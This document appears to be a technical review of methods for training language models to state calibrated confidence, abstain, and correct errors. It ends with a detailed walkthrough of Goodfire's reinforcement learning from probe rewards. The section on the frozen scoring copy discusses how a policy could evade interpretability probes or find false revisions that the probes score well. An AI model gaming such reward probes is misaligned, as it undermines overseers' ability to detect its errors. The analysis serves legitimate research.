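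Cacioli planned to train the model only on questions for which its most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false answers. This filter removed 893 of 2,000 questions, including all 729 that the model never got right. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were 95%, so the model could reduce its loss by always stating high confidence. After this training failed, Cacioli removed the filter and trained again. As a control, Cacioli trained another model on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled.

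| Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 new trivia questions | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Planned training, with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Later training, without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% |
| Without the filter, shuffled targets | 0.501 | – |

The rescued model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and on 77% of those it rated 95%, which gives a calibration error of about 0.18. Its training targets were also mostly at the two extremes, because the model was either always right or always wrong on 85% of the training questions.

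The successful version was found after the planned one failed, so it deserves less weight than a planned result, because a researcher can keep changing the method until something works. Cacioli calls it exploratory. It also reused the evaluation questions on which the planned version had failed, and it comes from one model and one training run. But the reason for the original failure is clear from the targets alone, and the shuffled control rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning in this format would have helped. Xi and colleagues provide independent support, since they found that training Qwen on the share of right answers raised the AUROC of its confidence on TriviaQA from 0.825 to 0.878. It is therefore reasonable to believe that such targets can work, but the size of the gain in Gemma is provisional.

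Two of the paper's other figures need more caution. Cacioli estimates that the trained model kept 77.5% of the signal in the ten samples, by dividing the model's AUROC of 0.774 by the samples' AUROC of 0.999. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the model kept only 55% of the signal above chance. The 0.999 is also inflated, because the count of right samples already uses the answer key. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but part of the rise may come from a change in the trained model's answer format. The shuffled control gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

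The training changed Gemma's confidence, but it also lowered its accuracy on trivia by about 7.5 points. The drop was about the same with or without the filter, so the false answers in the unfiltered data can't be the main cause of the drop. A linear probe on the original model reached an AUROC of 0.837, but Cacioli did not use the probe for training in this study.

Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) uses probe scores as training targets in eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the models of up to 32 billion, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In Llama 8B, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.836 over six training runs. At 70 billion parameters, the reported success came from a program that read the probabilities the model gave to different confidence tokens, which closed 66% of the gap to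 the probe. The main comparison is with the probe, so it doesn't show whether correctness labels would have worked as well. The training targeted the stated confidence, which an outside program could then use to decide when to look something up.

Some methods don't need an answer key. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) adds hedges to a model's sampled answers according to how much the samples vary, then fine-tunes the model on the result. This is meant to change the wording of the answers without changing their distribution. A model that gives the same false answer in every sample will still state it without a hedge.

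*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trains a model's stated confidence to match P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true. The method makes small updates to the model during use, but always computes P(True) with the original weights so that the updates can't distort the target. It reduced calibration error by 56% to 78% in four small models, and the trained confidence was better calibrated than P(True). As with Probe-SD, the training targets only the stated number.

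### Training the model to abstain

Early work used output probabilities to decide when a model should decline to answer. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, had Llama 2 answer trivia questions and recorded the lowest token probability in each answer. They fine-tuned the model to keep its answer when that probability was above a high threshold and to admit ignorance when it was below a low one, leaving out the questions in between. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* instead trained the model to state a probability, which was derived from uncertainty estimates using held-out questions.

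Chen and colleagues compared training on the model's own signal with training on correctness labels. Their score averages two rates: how often the model still answers questions it used to get right, and how often it declines or corrects those it used to get wrong. On TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, correctness labels scored higher, by 79.4 to 75.0 for the 7B model and 82.0 to 73.3 for the 13B model. On two other trivia sets, the model's own signal scored about three to four points higher in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. After training on its own signal, the 7B model declined or corrected 74% of its former errors on TriviaQA but lost 24% of its right answers.

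In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe instead of token probabilities. They argue that questions near the probe's boundary make poor training examples, because the model may have guessed right or failed for an incidental reason. They keep only the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary, then train the model to give the correct answer where the probe predicts success and to say "I don't know" where it predicts failure.

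The table compares this method with training on right-or-wrong labels and with training on the probe's verdicts without the selection. The score, out of 100, is high only if the model both answers the questions it can get right and abstains on the rest. The figures for the other sets are averages over three datasets.

| Training labels | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, other sets | Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B, other sets |
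|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 74.4 | 49.2 | 75.0 | 46.3 |
| Probe's verdict | 75.7 | 49.9 | 73.3 | 46.3 |
| Probe's verdict, clearest quarter only | 77.1 | 54.3 | 77.6 | 47.7 |

Replacing correctness labels with the probe's predictions made almost no difference on average. The improvement came from dropping borderline questions, which a researcher could also identify by sampling several answers to each question and finding the questions that the model only sometimes gets right.

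Learning when to abstain may also improve how well a model reports its confidence. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B learned only to choose between answering a question and delegating it. Its stated confidence then tracked the uncertainty in its answers more closely, even though the training included no confidence ratings. However, uncertainty doesn't reveal every error, because a model can be certain of a false answer and so have no reason to delegate the question.

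Cheang and colleagues found that this kind of error is also hard to remove by training. They fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions where its false answers had little connection to what it knew about the subject. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those where its false answers drew on knowledge of the subject. Training on this second kind raised that figure only to 33%. The training labels were based on whether the answers were false, not on a probe's estimate, so a more accurate probe would not have fixed the problem.

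## Can a model learn to use its error signal without a probe?

Researchers can train the model itself on the same right-or-wrong labels they use to train a probe. They can train it to predict its own accuracy or correct its mistakes, or reward it for judging its own answers well. If one of these methods worked as well as a good probe, nobody would need to read the activations. The difficult cases are the false answers that a model gives consistently, which Cheang and colleagues found hard to remove by fine-tuning.

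### Learning to predict accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction without answering the question first. The training target was the probability the original model gave to the correct option. The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology might be tested on ophthalmology.

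The average correlation between the models' confidence estimates and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of this gain may come from a change of format, because the trained models gave their estimates through an extra output on the last layer instead of in words. As with Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), the training changed the model as well as this output. The adapted model could no longer answer questions, so a working system would need the original weights to answer and the adapted ones to estimate confidence.

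The trained estimates followed two different signals. On questions similar to the training data, they followed the model's true accuracy. On less familiar questions, they followed how concentrated the model's answers were, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency:

C = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options, and H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. C is 0 if the model gives all the options equal probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one.

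Suppose a model is asked 20 times whether Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus or Neptune has the most known moons, and it answers Jupiter 19 times and Saturn, the correct answer, once. Its accuracy is 0.05. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, H is 0.199 and log 4 is 1.386, so C is 0.86. If the model had answered Saturn 19 times and Jupiter once, its accuracy would be 0.95, but C would still be 0.86. C doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a model that reports C will be as confident in a consistent mistake as in a fact it knows.

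The same problem appeared in the experiments when Qwen3.5 9B predicted its accuracy on new medical topics. Its estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On many of these questions, the model almost always chose the same wrong option, but its estimates never fell below 25%, the score for guessing among four options. In arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' estimates followed consistency again.

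The arithmetic result may involve little self-knowledge. The test problems were multiplications by a single digit, and the training data contained both easier sums and harder multiplications. Yax and colleagues compare this kind of accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from the model's past results. An observer could also judge an arithmetic problem's difficulty from the length of its numbers.

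Consistency tracking looks more like a signal from inside the model. It appeared early in training and remained when the researchers moved the extra output to the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared. With further training on science and medicine, the estimates came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on new topics. The models had learned how well they did on particular questions, which did not help them recognise errors elsewhere.

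An estimate of consistency is still useful because it avoids the need to sample many answers. But this training would make a probe unnecessary only if the resulting model could still answer questions and ranked its answers on new topics as well as a good probe does. The model wouldn't need to detect every mistake it makes consistently, because probes miss many of these too, as in Xi and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment.

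Correctness labels can also teach a model to rely on superficial clues. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, to state how likely they were to succeed. Their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in one simulated environment, from 0.58 to 0.72 in another and from 0.46 to 0.85 in a third. A simple predictor using only the number of steps and the output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agents in the first two environments.

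### Learning to correct mistakes

A model may be able to correct an error but fail to do so in its own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3 but left the same statement uncorrected in its own response.

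Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but 20 of 100 in its own responses has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that answer without extended reasoning.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would leave about 7%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 14B answered correctly 11.7% of the time without "Wait" and 86.8% of the time with it. With reasoning on, it scored 84.3%. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but did not start doing so on their own.

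Tsui traces the failure to the fine-tuning data. In five common datasets of instructions and responses, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

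These results don't show that the models can tell when they are wrong. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that reconsidered everything would do well. Adding "Wait" to every answer wouldn't require a probe, but it would replace one only if it changed wrong answers much more often than right ones.

The benchmark's errors were also planted. Tsui separately collected errors that models had made themselves and showed them to the models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models could have corrected, since they may lack the knowledge to fix the rest.

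Planted errors were also poor training material. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur et al., 2025) fine-tuned three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted mistakes. Each mistake was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training loss excluded the wrong steps so that the models would learn to recognise and repair mistakes without learning to make them.

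The researchers then gave each model a solution that stopped just after its first error. Some of these errors were planted, and the others were natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

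Even in the last case, the model corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. Training on planted errors raised overall multiplication accuracy by less than five points. In Sudoku, it added about ten points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

Unrealistic planted errors can't explain the drop in multiplication, because the program that planted mistakes exactly reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors there within 10,000 attempts per error. More likely, as in Goel and colleagues' test, planted errors are easier to detect because they clash with what the model would have written, while its natural errors don't. This would also explain why Qwen wrote the same wrong step again in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural multiplication error.

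Wu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does better because the model practises on its own errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also credits reinforcement learning, rather than supervised fine-tuning, with making self-correction usable.

But when training rewards only right answers, a model's other behaviour can vary widely between runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied a small Qwen model that combined four numbers to reach a target. The model first learned from examples to admit when it had failed. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds, rewarding only success. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

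Adding the paragraph break that came before admissions in the training examples made these models admit failure more often and more consistently. Telling them that a checker had found the attempt wrong did not make them any more consistent, so a lack of information about the error was not their main obstacle. A warning from a probe might have had just as little effect. Feng and colleagues' results also mean that one successful training run isn't enough to show that a method reliably teaches a model to admit its errors.

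### Rewarding refusals

Researchers can instead make the desired behaviour part of the reward. In 2024, two groups did this with methods both named Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF).

The version in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* still used a probe during training. A labelling program combined the probe's score with three other scores, which measured how well the sampled answers agreed with one another and with the right answer. If the model seemed able to answer correctly, the program ranked a correct response above an expression of uncertainty; otherwise, it ranked an expression of uncertainty above a false answer. The researchers trained a reward model, a network that scores responses, on these rankings, then used it for reinforcement learning.

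Four of the five models improved by 0.8 to 5.4 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the fifth lost 0.6. The labels combined four scores, so it is unclear how much the probe contributed. The TruthfulQA results also don't show whether the models expressed doubt about the questions they would have got wrong.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, used no probe. They sampled several answers to each arithmetic problem and checked them with a calculator. They then trained a reward model to prefer answering over refusing when every answer was right, refusing over answering when every answer was wrong, and a right answer over a wrong one when the results were mixed. For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, they used no answer key and favoured answering whenever more than half of the samples agreed.

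| Llama 2 7B | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, before training | 36.1% | 59.4% | 4.5% |
| Arithmetic, after training | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, before training | 24.6% | 73.8% | 1.6% |
| GSM8K, after training | 17.0% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

In arithmetic, wrong answers fell by 80% and right answers by 12%, so the model was far more likely to refuse where it would have been wrong. However, it may have learned to refuse calculations with long numbers, which needs no internal error signal. On the word problems, wrong answers fell by 45% and right answers by 31%, so its refusals were much less selective.

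Labels based on agreement also fail on the question about moons. The model answers Jupiter in 19 of 20 samples, so Xu and colleagues' rule would train it to keep answering. A method like this could replace a probe only if the trained model refused as selectively on questions whose wording doesn't reveal their difficulty as it did on arithmetic.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

A newer method, RLMF, rewards a model partly for judging its own performance. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale University and Google Research describe it in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

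The model writes a response and gives a confidence score for each sentence. The researchers estimate its underlying confidence in the sentence from how consistently it makes the same claim across repeated samples. They count the score as faithful if it is close enough to this estimate. F is the share of sentences with faithful scores, and F̂ is the model's own prediction of F. The accuracy of this prediction is

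Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

The reinforcement learning method compares several responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a response is more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies the part of its advantage that comes from faithfulness by 1 + Z.

Suppose three of a response's four confidence scores are faithful, so F is 0.75, and this part of its advantage is 0.2. If the model predicts 0.75, Z is 1 and the 0.2 rises to 0.40. If it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the 0.2 rises to 0.35. Self-assessment therefore only changes how strongly training reinforces responses that are already more faithful than average.

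The table gives average faithfulness over ten test sets, where 1 is perfect.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-assessment factor | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Liu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The 63% is for Qwen, which the standard method left slightly worse than before training. The difference was smaller on PopQA, the training set, where Qwen scored 0.85 with their method and 0.75 with the standard one, and Llama scored 0.85 and 0.82. The main benefit was better transfer to other tasks.

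Faithful confidence isn't necessarily accurate. If the model falsely answers Jupiter in 95% of samples, a perfectly faithful confidence score for that answer is 95%. Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning on sampled agreement has the same limitation. RLMF's reward also includes terms for correctness and for calibration against the facts, but its calibration results are mixed. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, RLMF improved the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.19 in Qwen but worsened it from 0.20 to 0.26 in Llama.

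RLMF could already remove the need to sample many answers to find out how consistent a model is. To replace an error probe, RLMF would have to produce confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well as a probe on the same model, including when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

### Comparing trained confidence with a probe

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made this comparison for a method called RLCR, which uses correctness labels to reward both the answer and the model's stated confidence:

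R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, so the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the answer's probability of being right. That maximum is p². A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.49 by stating 70%, but only 0.40 by stating 100%. The first term is needed because the model could otherwise get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. With the first term included, that answer gets a reward of 0, and the maximum expected reward rises with p.

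The researchers used this reward to train Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and, separately, on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared the trained model's stated confidence with two classifiers applied to a version rewarded only for right answers. One classifier was a linear probe, and the other was a second language model trained to judge the answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

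| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Other sets, after HotpotQA training | Mathematics | Other sets, after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Second language model | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correct answers, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On the other datasets, RLCR's calibration error was still 0.21.

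RLCR beat the probe in every column, but the probe was weak. It used only the last layer, and on HotpotQA it did much worse than the probability of the answer's tokens. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), by contrast, a different estimator that used the model's activations beat confidence trained by reinforcement learning, by 0.161 AUROC on the training task and 0.078 on other tasks. The paper suggests that overfitting made earlier estimators look worse than they should have.

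Training with this kind of reward can also fail. Xi and colleagues tried it on Qwen3 14B for 437 steps, and the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. They did little tuning, so a better setup might have worked.

RLCR has therefore shown that a model can learn to give useful confidence estimates without a probe, but not that these estimates can match a strong probe's. A fair comparison would use the same model and labels for RLCR and the probe, choose the probe's layer and token carefully, and repeat the training several times.

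Probes would still be useful even if training without them worked equally well. RLCR needs a right answer for every training question, and RLMF also needs repeated samples. A trained probe can score new, unlabelled text, so it could supply rewards for long, open-ended responses that have no answer key.

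## How does reinforcement learning from probe feedback work?

A long factual answer may contain dozens of claims, with no answer key to check them against. A language model with web search can check such claims, but a training run needs millions of checks. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published a method that does this checking once, before training starts. They had a larger model fact-check Gemma 3 12B's writing, trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations, and then used the probe scores as the reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), where a feature is a property that the activations encode.

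### Five million checked claims

The prompts come from LongFact++, a set of questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biography, medicine, history and law. One asks for the technical specifications of the F-22 fighter's engines. The researchers used 20,040 prompts for training, 1,024 for validation and 999 for the final test. They added a request to each prompt for as many names, numbers, dates and other specifics as possible. This produced more claims to check and made it harder for Gemma to avoid errors by being vague, so Gemma probably made more mistakes here than it would in ordinary use.

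Gemma wrote four answers to each training and validation prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then listed every verifiable claim in each answer. In a second pass, it searched the web and labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. It did this twice for every claim, and claims with conflicting labels counted as unsettled. This produced 4,973,769 labelled claims from 76,849 answers. Of these, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were unsupported and 11.6% were unsettled. An average answer contained 65 claims, about 15 of them unsupported.

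The method also needed examples of good and bad revisions. For each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims, Gemma received the answer up to that point and a note that a grader had flagged the claim as possibly false. The prompt attributed the answer to a "student". Gemma then wrote a short continuation that maintained, corrected or retracted the claim. It corrected 47.7% of the claims, maintained 39.5% and retracted 12.8%. Gemini then graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search.

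| Gemma's revision | Number graded | Successful | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 513,824 | 14.7% | Left the original error unresolved (72.9%) |
| Retraction | 145,515 | 69.4% | Withdrew the wrong part of the claim (30.0%) |

The prompt told Gemma to correct a claim only if it knew the truth, but only about one in seven corrections succeeded. Retracting a claim is easier, but it can still go wrong. In one test answer, the trained model invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court tax case. When it retracted the claim, it also cast doubt on whether the case existed.

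The researchers checked more than 500 examples from the labelling process by hand. Even so, a correction can be graded as successful without replacing the false detail with a true one. In another test answer, the trained model withdrew an invented 2010 study on cancer cells and wrote instead that numerous studies had established the link. Gemini graded this as a successful correction, although the new answer named no real study.

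### Four probes

Two of the probes find errors and the other two grade revisions. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, and all four probes use activations from layer 20, layer 30 or both.

| Probe | What it predicts | Design | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Transformer with 4 layers and a width of 128 | 20 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | Attention probe with 16 heads | 20 and 30 |
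| Correction | Which of five grades a correction would get | Attention probe with 32 heads | 20 |
| Retraction | Which of three grades a retraction would get | Attention probe with 8 heads | 20 and 30 |

The localisation probe is a very small network, built like a language model, that takes Gemma's activations as input instead of words. It predicts at each token whether the current claim continues, which divides the text into claims for the classification probe to evaluate.

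A claim or a revision covers many tokens, and the important ones can appear anywhere in it. An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most heavily. For each token t, it turns the activation vector hₜ into a key kₜ and a value vₜ by multiplying it by two learned matrices. Each head then compares the keys with a learned query q and averages the values:

aₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ/√d)

pooled vector = Σₜ aₜvₜ

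Here d is the length of the query. The weights aₜ add up to 1, so a token whose key closely matches the query dominates the average. A final linear step converts the pooled vectors from all the heads into probabilities. In the two grading probes, Prasad and colleagues found high attention on names and on words that relate one thing to another. For a failed correction, more of the attention fell on punctuation.

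These probes are much larger than the linear ones in most of the studies so far. A linear probe on one of Gemma's activation vectors has 3,841 weights, while each attention probe has about 8 to 16 million. A probe this large, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples or more, may do some of the error detection itself. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that Gemma represents the error internally than a linear probe's success would be, though that matters little if the only aim is a good reward.

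The correction probe has five grades: fixed, fixed with a new error added, not fixed, merely retracted, and maintained. The retraction probe has three: correct retraction, wrong part retracted, and no real retraction. In both cases, the score is the probability the probe assigns to the one successful grade.

These scores favour corrections over retractions even before the reward rules apply. The researchers counted successful corrections double when training the correction probe, because they were rare, and gave successful retractions half weight, because they were common. If a revision has an even chance of success, a perfectly fitted probe would score it 0.67 as a correction but 0.33 as a retraction.

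### From a flagged claim to a reward

Training starts with three identical copies of Gemma. The first is the policy, which gets updated. The second stays frozen and supplies the activations for the probes. The third is a reference for measuring how far the policy has drifted.

In one of the test answers, the trained model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens's attempt to buy Alstom's rail-signalling business in 2005. The Commission did block a Siemens–Alstom merger, but in 2019. If the policy wrote this claim during training, it would go through the following steps:

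1. The policy writes an answer that contains the claim.
2. The frozen copy processes the answer. The localisation probe marks out the claim, and the classification probe gives it a probability of being unsupported. At 0.7 or above, the claim is flagged.
3. The policy receives the answer up to the claim, along with the flagged claim itself, and writes 32 separate revisions. Each contains some reasoning, a choice to maintain, correct or retract, and the text of the revision.
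4. The frozen copy of Gemma rates the wording of each revision.
5. The correction or retraction probe scores the revisions that pass.
6. Training makes the better revisions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The ratings in step 4 come from prompting Gemma rather than from probes. Gemma rates whether the revision is legible, whether it "breaks character" by mentioning a student or grader, and whether it does what its label says. A retraction must name the part it withdraws, and a correction must name the error and offer a definite replacement. "She completed it elsewhere" fails as a correction because it doesn't say where. The prompts tell Gemma to ignore whether the revision is true, so the factual part of the reward depends entirely on the probes.

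The ratings act as gates on the probe's score:

- An illegible, badly formatted or overlong revision gets −0.2.
- A revision that lacks substance, breaks character or contradicts its own label gets 0.
- Any other correction gets the correction probe's score, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. If the replacement is less specific than the original claim, such as "the 1800s" in place of 1867, the reward can't exceed 0.65.
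- Any other retraction gets 0.65 × (s − λ), where s is the retraction probe's score. The difference s − λ is also limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95.

The number λ is an adjustable charge on retractions. Suppose it currently stands at 0.1 and the policy has written four revisions of the Siemens claim. (The revisions and scores are invented, and a real group has 32 members.)

| Revision | Probe score | Reward | Advantage | Scaled advantage |
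|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not 2005; the Commission blocked the deal in 2019 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.44 | +1.76 |
| Not 2005; the Commission blocked the deal in 2012 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.96 |
| I'm not sure the Commission blocked this deal in 2005 | 0.90 | 0.52 | +0.16 | +0.64 |
| Not 2005; the Commission blocked the deal in some other year | Not used | 0 | −0.36 | −1.44 |

The retraction's reward is 0.65 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.52. The last revision gets 0 because "some other year" is not a definite replacement. The average reward is 0.36. Each advantage is its reward minus this average, as in RLMF.

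Both corrections that name a year pass every rating, so only the probe can distinguish 2019 from 2012, and only to the extent that the frozen Gemma's activations differ between the two. If Gemma consistently dated the merger to 2012, the probe might well score the false correction higher, and training would then reinforce it.

### From advantages to new weights

To update the model, Prasad and colleagues adapted ScaleRL, a published training recipe. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ScaleRL builds on GRPO, a method that compares answers to the same prompt, and takes its update rule from another method, CISPO.

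The last column of the table shows the scaled advantages, which are the advantages divided by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.25 in the example).

 

RLFR scales by the standard deviation across the whole batch rather than within each group. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced ScaleRL, compared these two options and no scaling, and chose the whole batch because it did marginally better. The choice matters when the rewards within a group are close together. If all the revisions of one claim earn between 0.59 and 0.61, dividing by that group's tiny deviation would make these trivial differences count as much as the gap between a true correction and a false one, whereas dividing by the batch's deviation keeps them small.

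If every revision in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. ScaleRL drops such groups, which improved its final performance. RLFR drops them too, and it starts each batch with twice as many flagged claims as needed so that enough remain.

The update rule then adjusts the policy's weights to increase

Σₜ min(ρₜ, 4) · A · log π(yₜ)

Here A is the revision's scaled advantage, yₜ is its token at position t, and π(yₜ) is the probability the policy gives that token. The ratio ρₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. The policy generates enough text for four updates at a time, so its weights have already changed by the fourth update, and ρₜ accounts for that change. If a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, ρₜ is 1.5. The ceiling of 4 stops a few tokens from dominating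 the update. The rule treats min(ρₜ, 4) as a fixed number when calculating the weight change.

A small penalty discourages the policy from giving its text a much higher probability than the reference copy does, which helps keep the revisions in natural language. The researchers replace the reference with the current policy every 192 updates, so in a run of 360 updates, the penalty measures drift from the original Gemma only for the first 192 and from the partly trained model after that.

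Each update uses 32 prompts with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. These answers yield 1,024 flagged claims with 32 revisions each, or 32,768 revisions. The full run of 360 updates uses about 11.8 million scored revisions, far more than the 660,000 that Gemini graded.

### Why a frozen copy does the scoring

The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the model, so the same text always gets the same score, and the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. The probes could have used the policy's own activations, which it produces anyway, but those change as its weights change. A score could then rise because the activations had changed, even if the revisions were no better.

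Prasad and colleagues chose this design so that the policy would not learn to evade the probes. A forum post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, repeats the common warning that optimising against a tool for inspecting models eventually degrades the tool. Freezing the copy prevents one form of evasion, but the policy could still find false revisions that the probes happen to score well.

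At the start of training, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so the reward reflects how the policy's own activations respond to its revision. As training changes the policy, the reward still comes from the original Gemma's activations, which are now responding to text written by a different model. RLFR therefore trains the policy on the error signal of an earlier version of itself, and nothing in the procedure requires the policy to use the error signal in its current activations.

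### Keeping corrections near 60%

A good correction is worth more to a reader than a good retraction, but without some adjustment the policy would probably learn to retract almost everything. At the success rates in the labelled data, and after accounting for the weighting of the examples, a typical correction would score about 0.26 and a typical retraction about 0.53. Multiplying the retraction's reward by 0.65 reduces it to about 0.35, which is still higher than the correction's.

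The researchers therefore set a target of 60% corrections and 40% retractions, and let λ adjust itself to maintain it:

new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (r − 0.4)

Here r is the share of retractions among the latest well-formed corrections and retractions. If 70% are retractions, λ rises by 0.06, and retracting becomes less rewarding. If only 30% are, λ falls by 0.02. With the typical scores above, the two actions would receive equal reward at a λ of about 0.14.

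The target applies to all the revisions together, so the policy can still choose differently from one claim to the next. In the Siemens example, a retraction gets a reward of 0.52, so a correction gets more only if the probe would score it above 0.52. A policy that could tell when it knew the right date would get more reward by correcting the claims where it did and retracting the rest. This choice between correcting and retracting is where RLFR most directly rewards the use of an internal signal, although the signal is about whether the model knows the right answer, not whether it has made an error.

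The 60% target reflects the researchers' preference, not an estimate of how often Gemma knows the truth. Only 14.7% of Gemma's original corrections succeeded, so the target may push the policy to guess at corrections when it should retract instead.

### What the rewards cost

Prasad and colleagues compared the cost of their reward with that of having Gemini check every revision. They did so for the first 300 updates, which use 9,830,400 revisions. Google charged $35 per thousand web searches, so one search per revision would cost

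32,768 × 300 × $35 / 1,000 = $344,064

This is an underestimate, because it leaves out Gemini's other charges and the revisions in groups that training discards.

For the probes, they multiplied the time spent computing rewards by the number of processors and the hourly price of each:

12.43 hours × 128 × $2.40 ≈ $3,818

That is about 0.04 cents per revision, roughly 90 times less than Gemini's 3.5 cents. Goodfire's announcement gives roughly $2,500 for all 360 updates, which is hard to reconcile with $3,818 for the rewards in the first 300 alone, but both figures are far below Gemini's cost.

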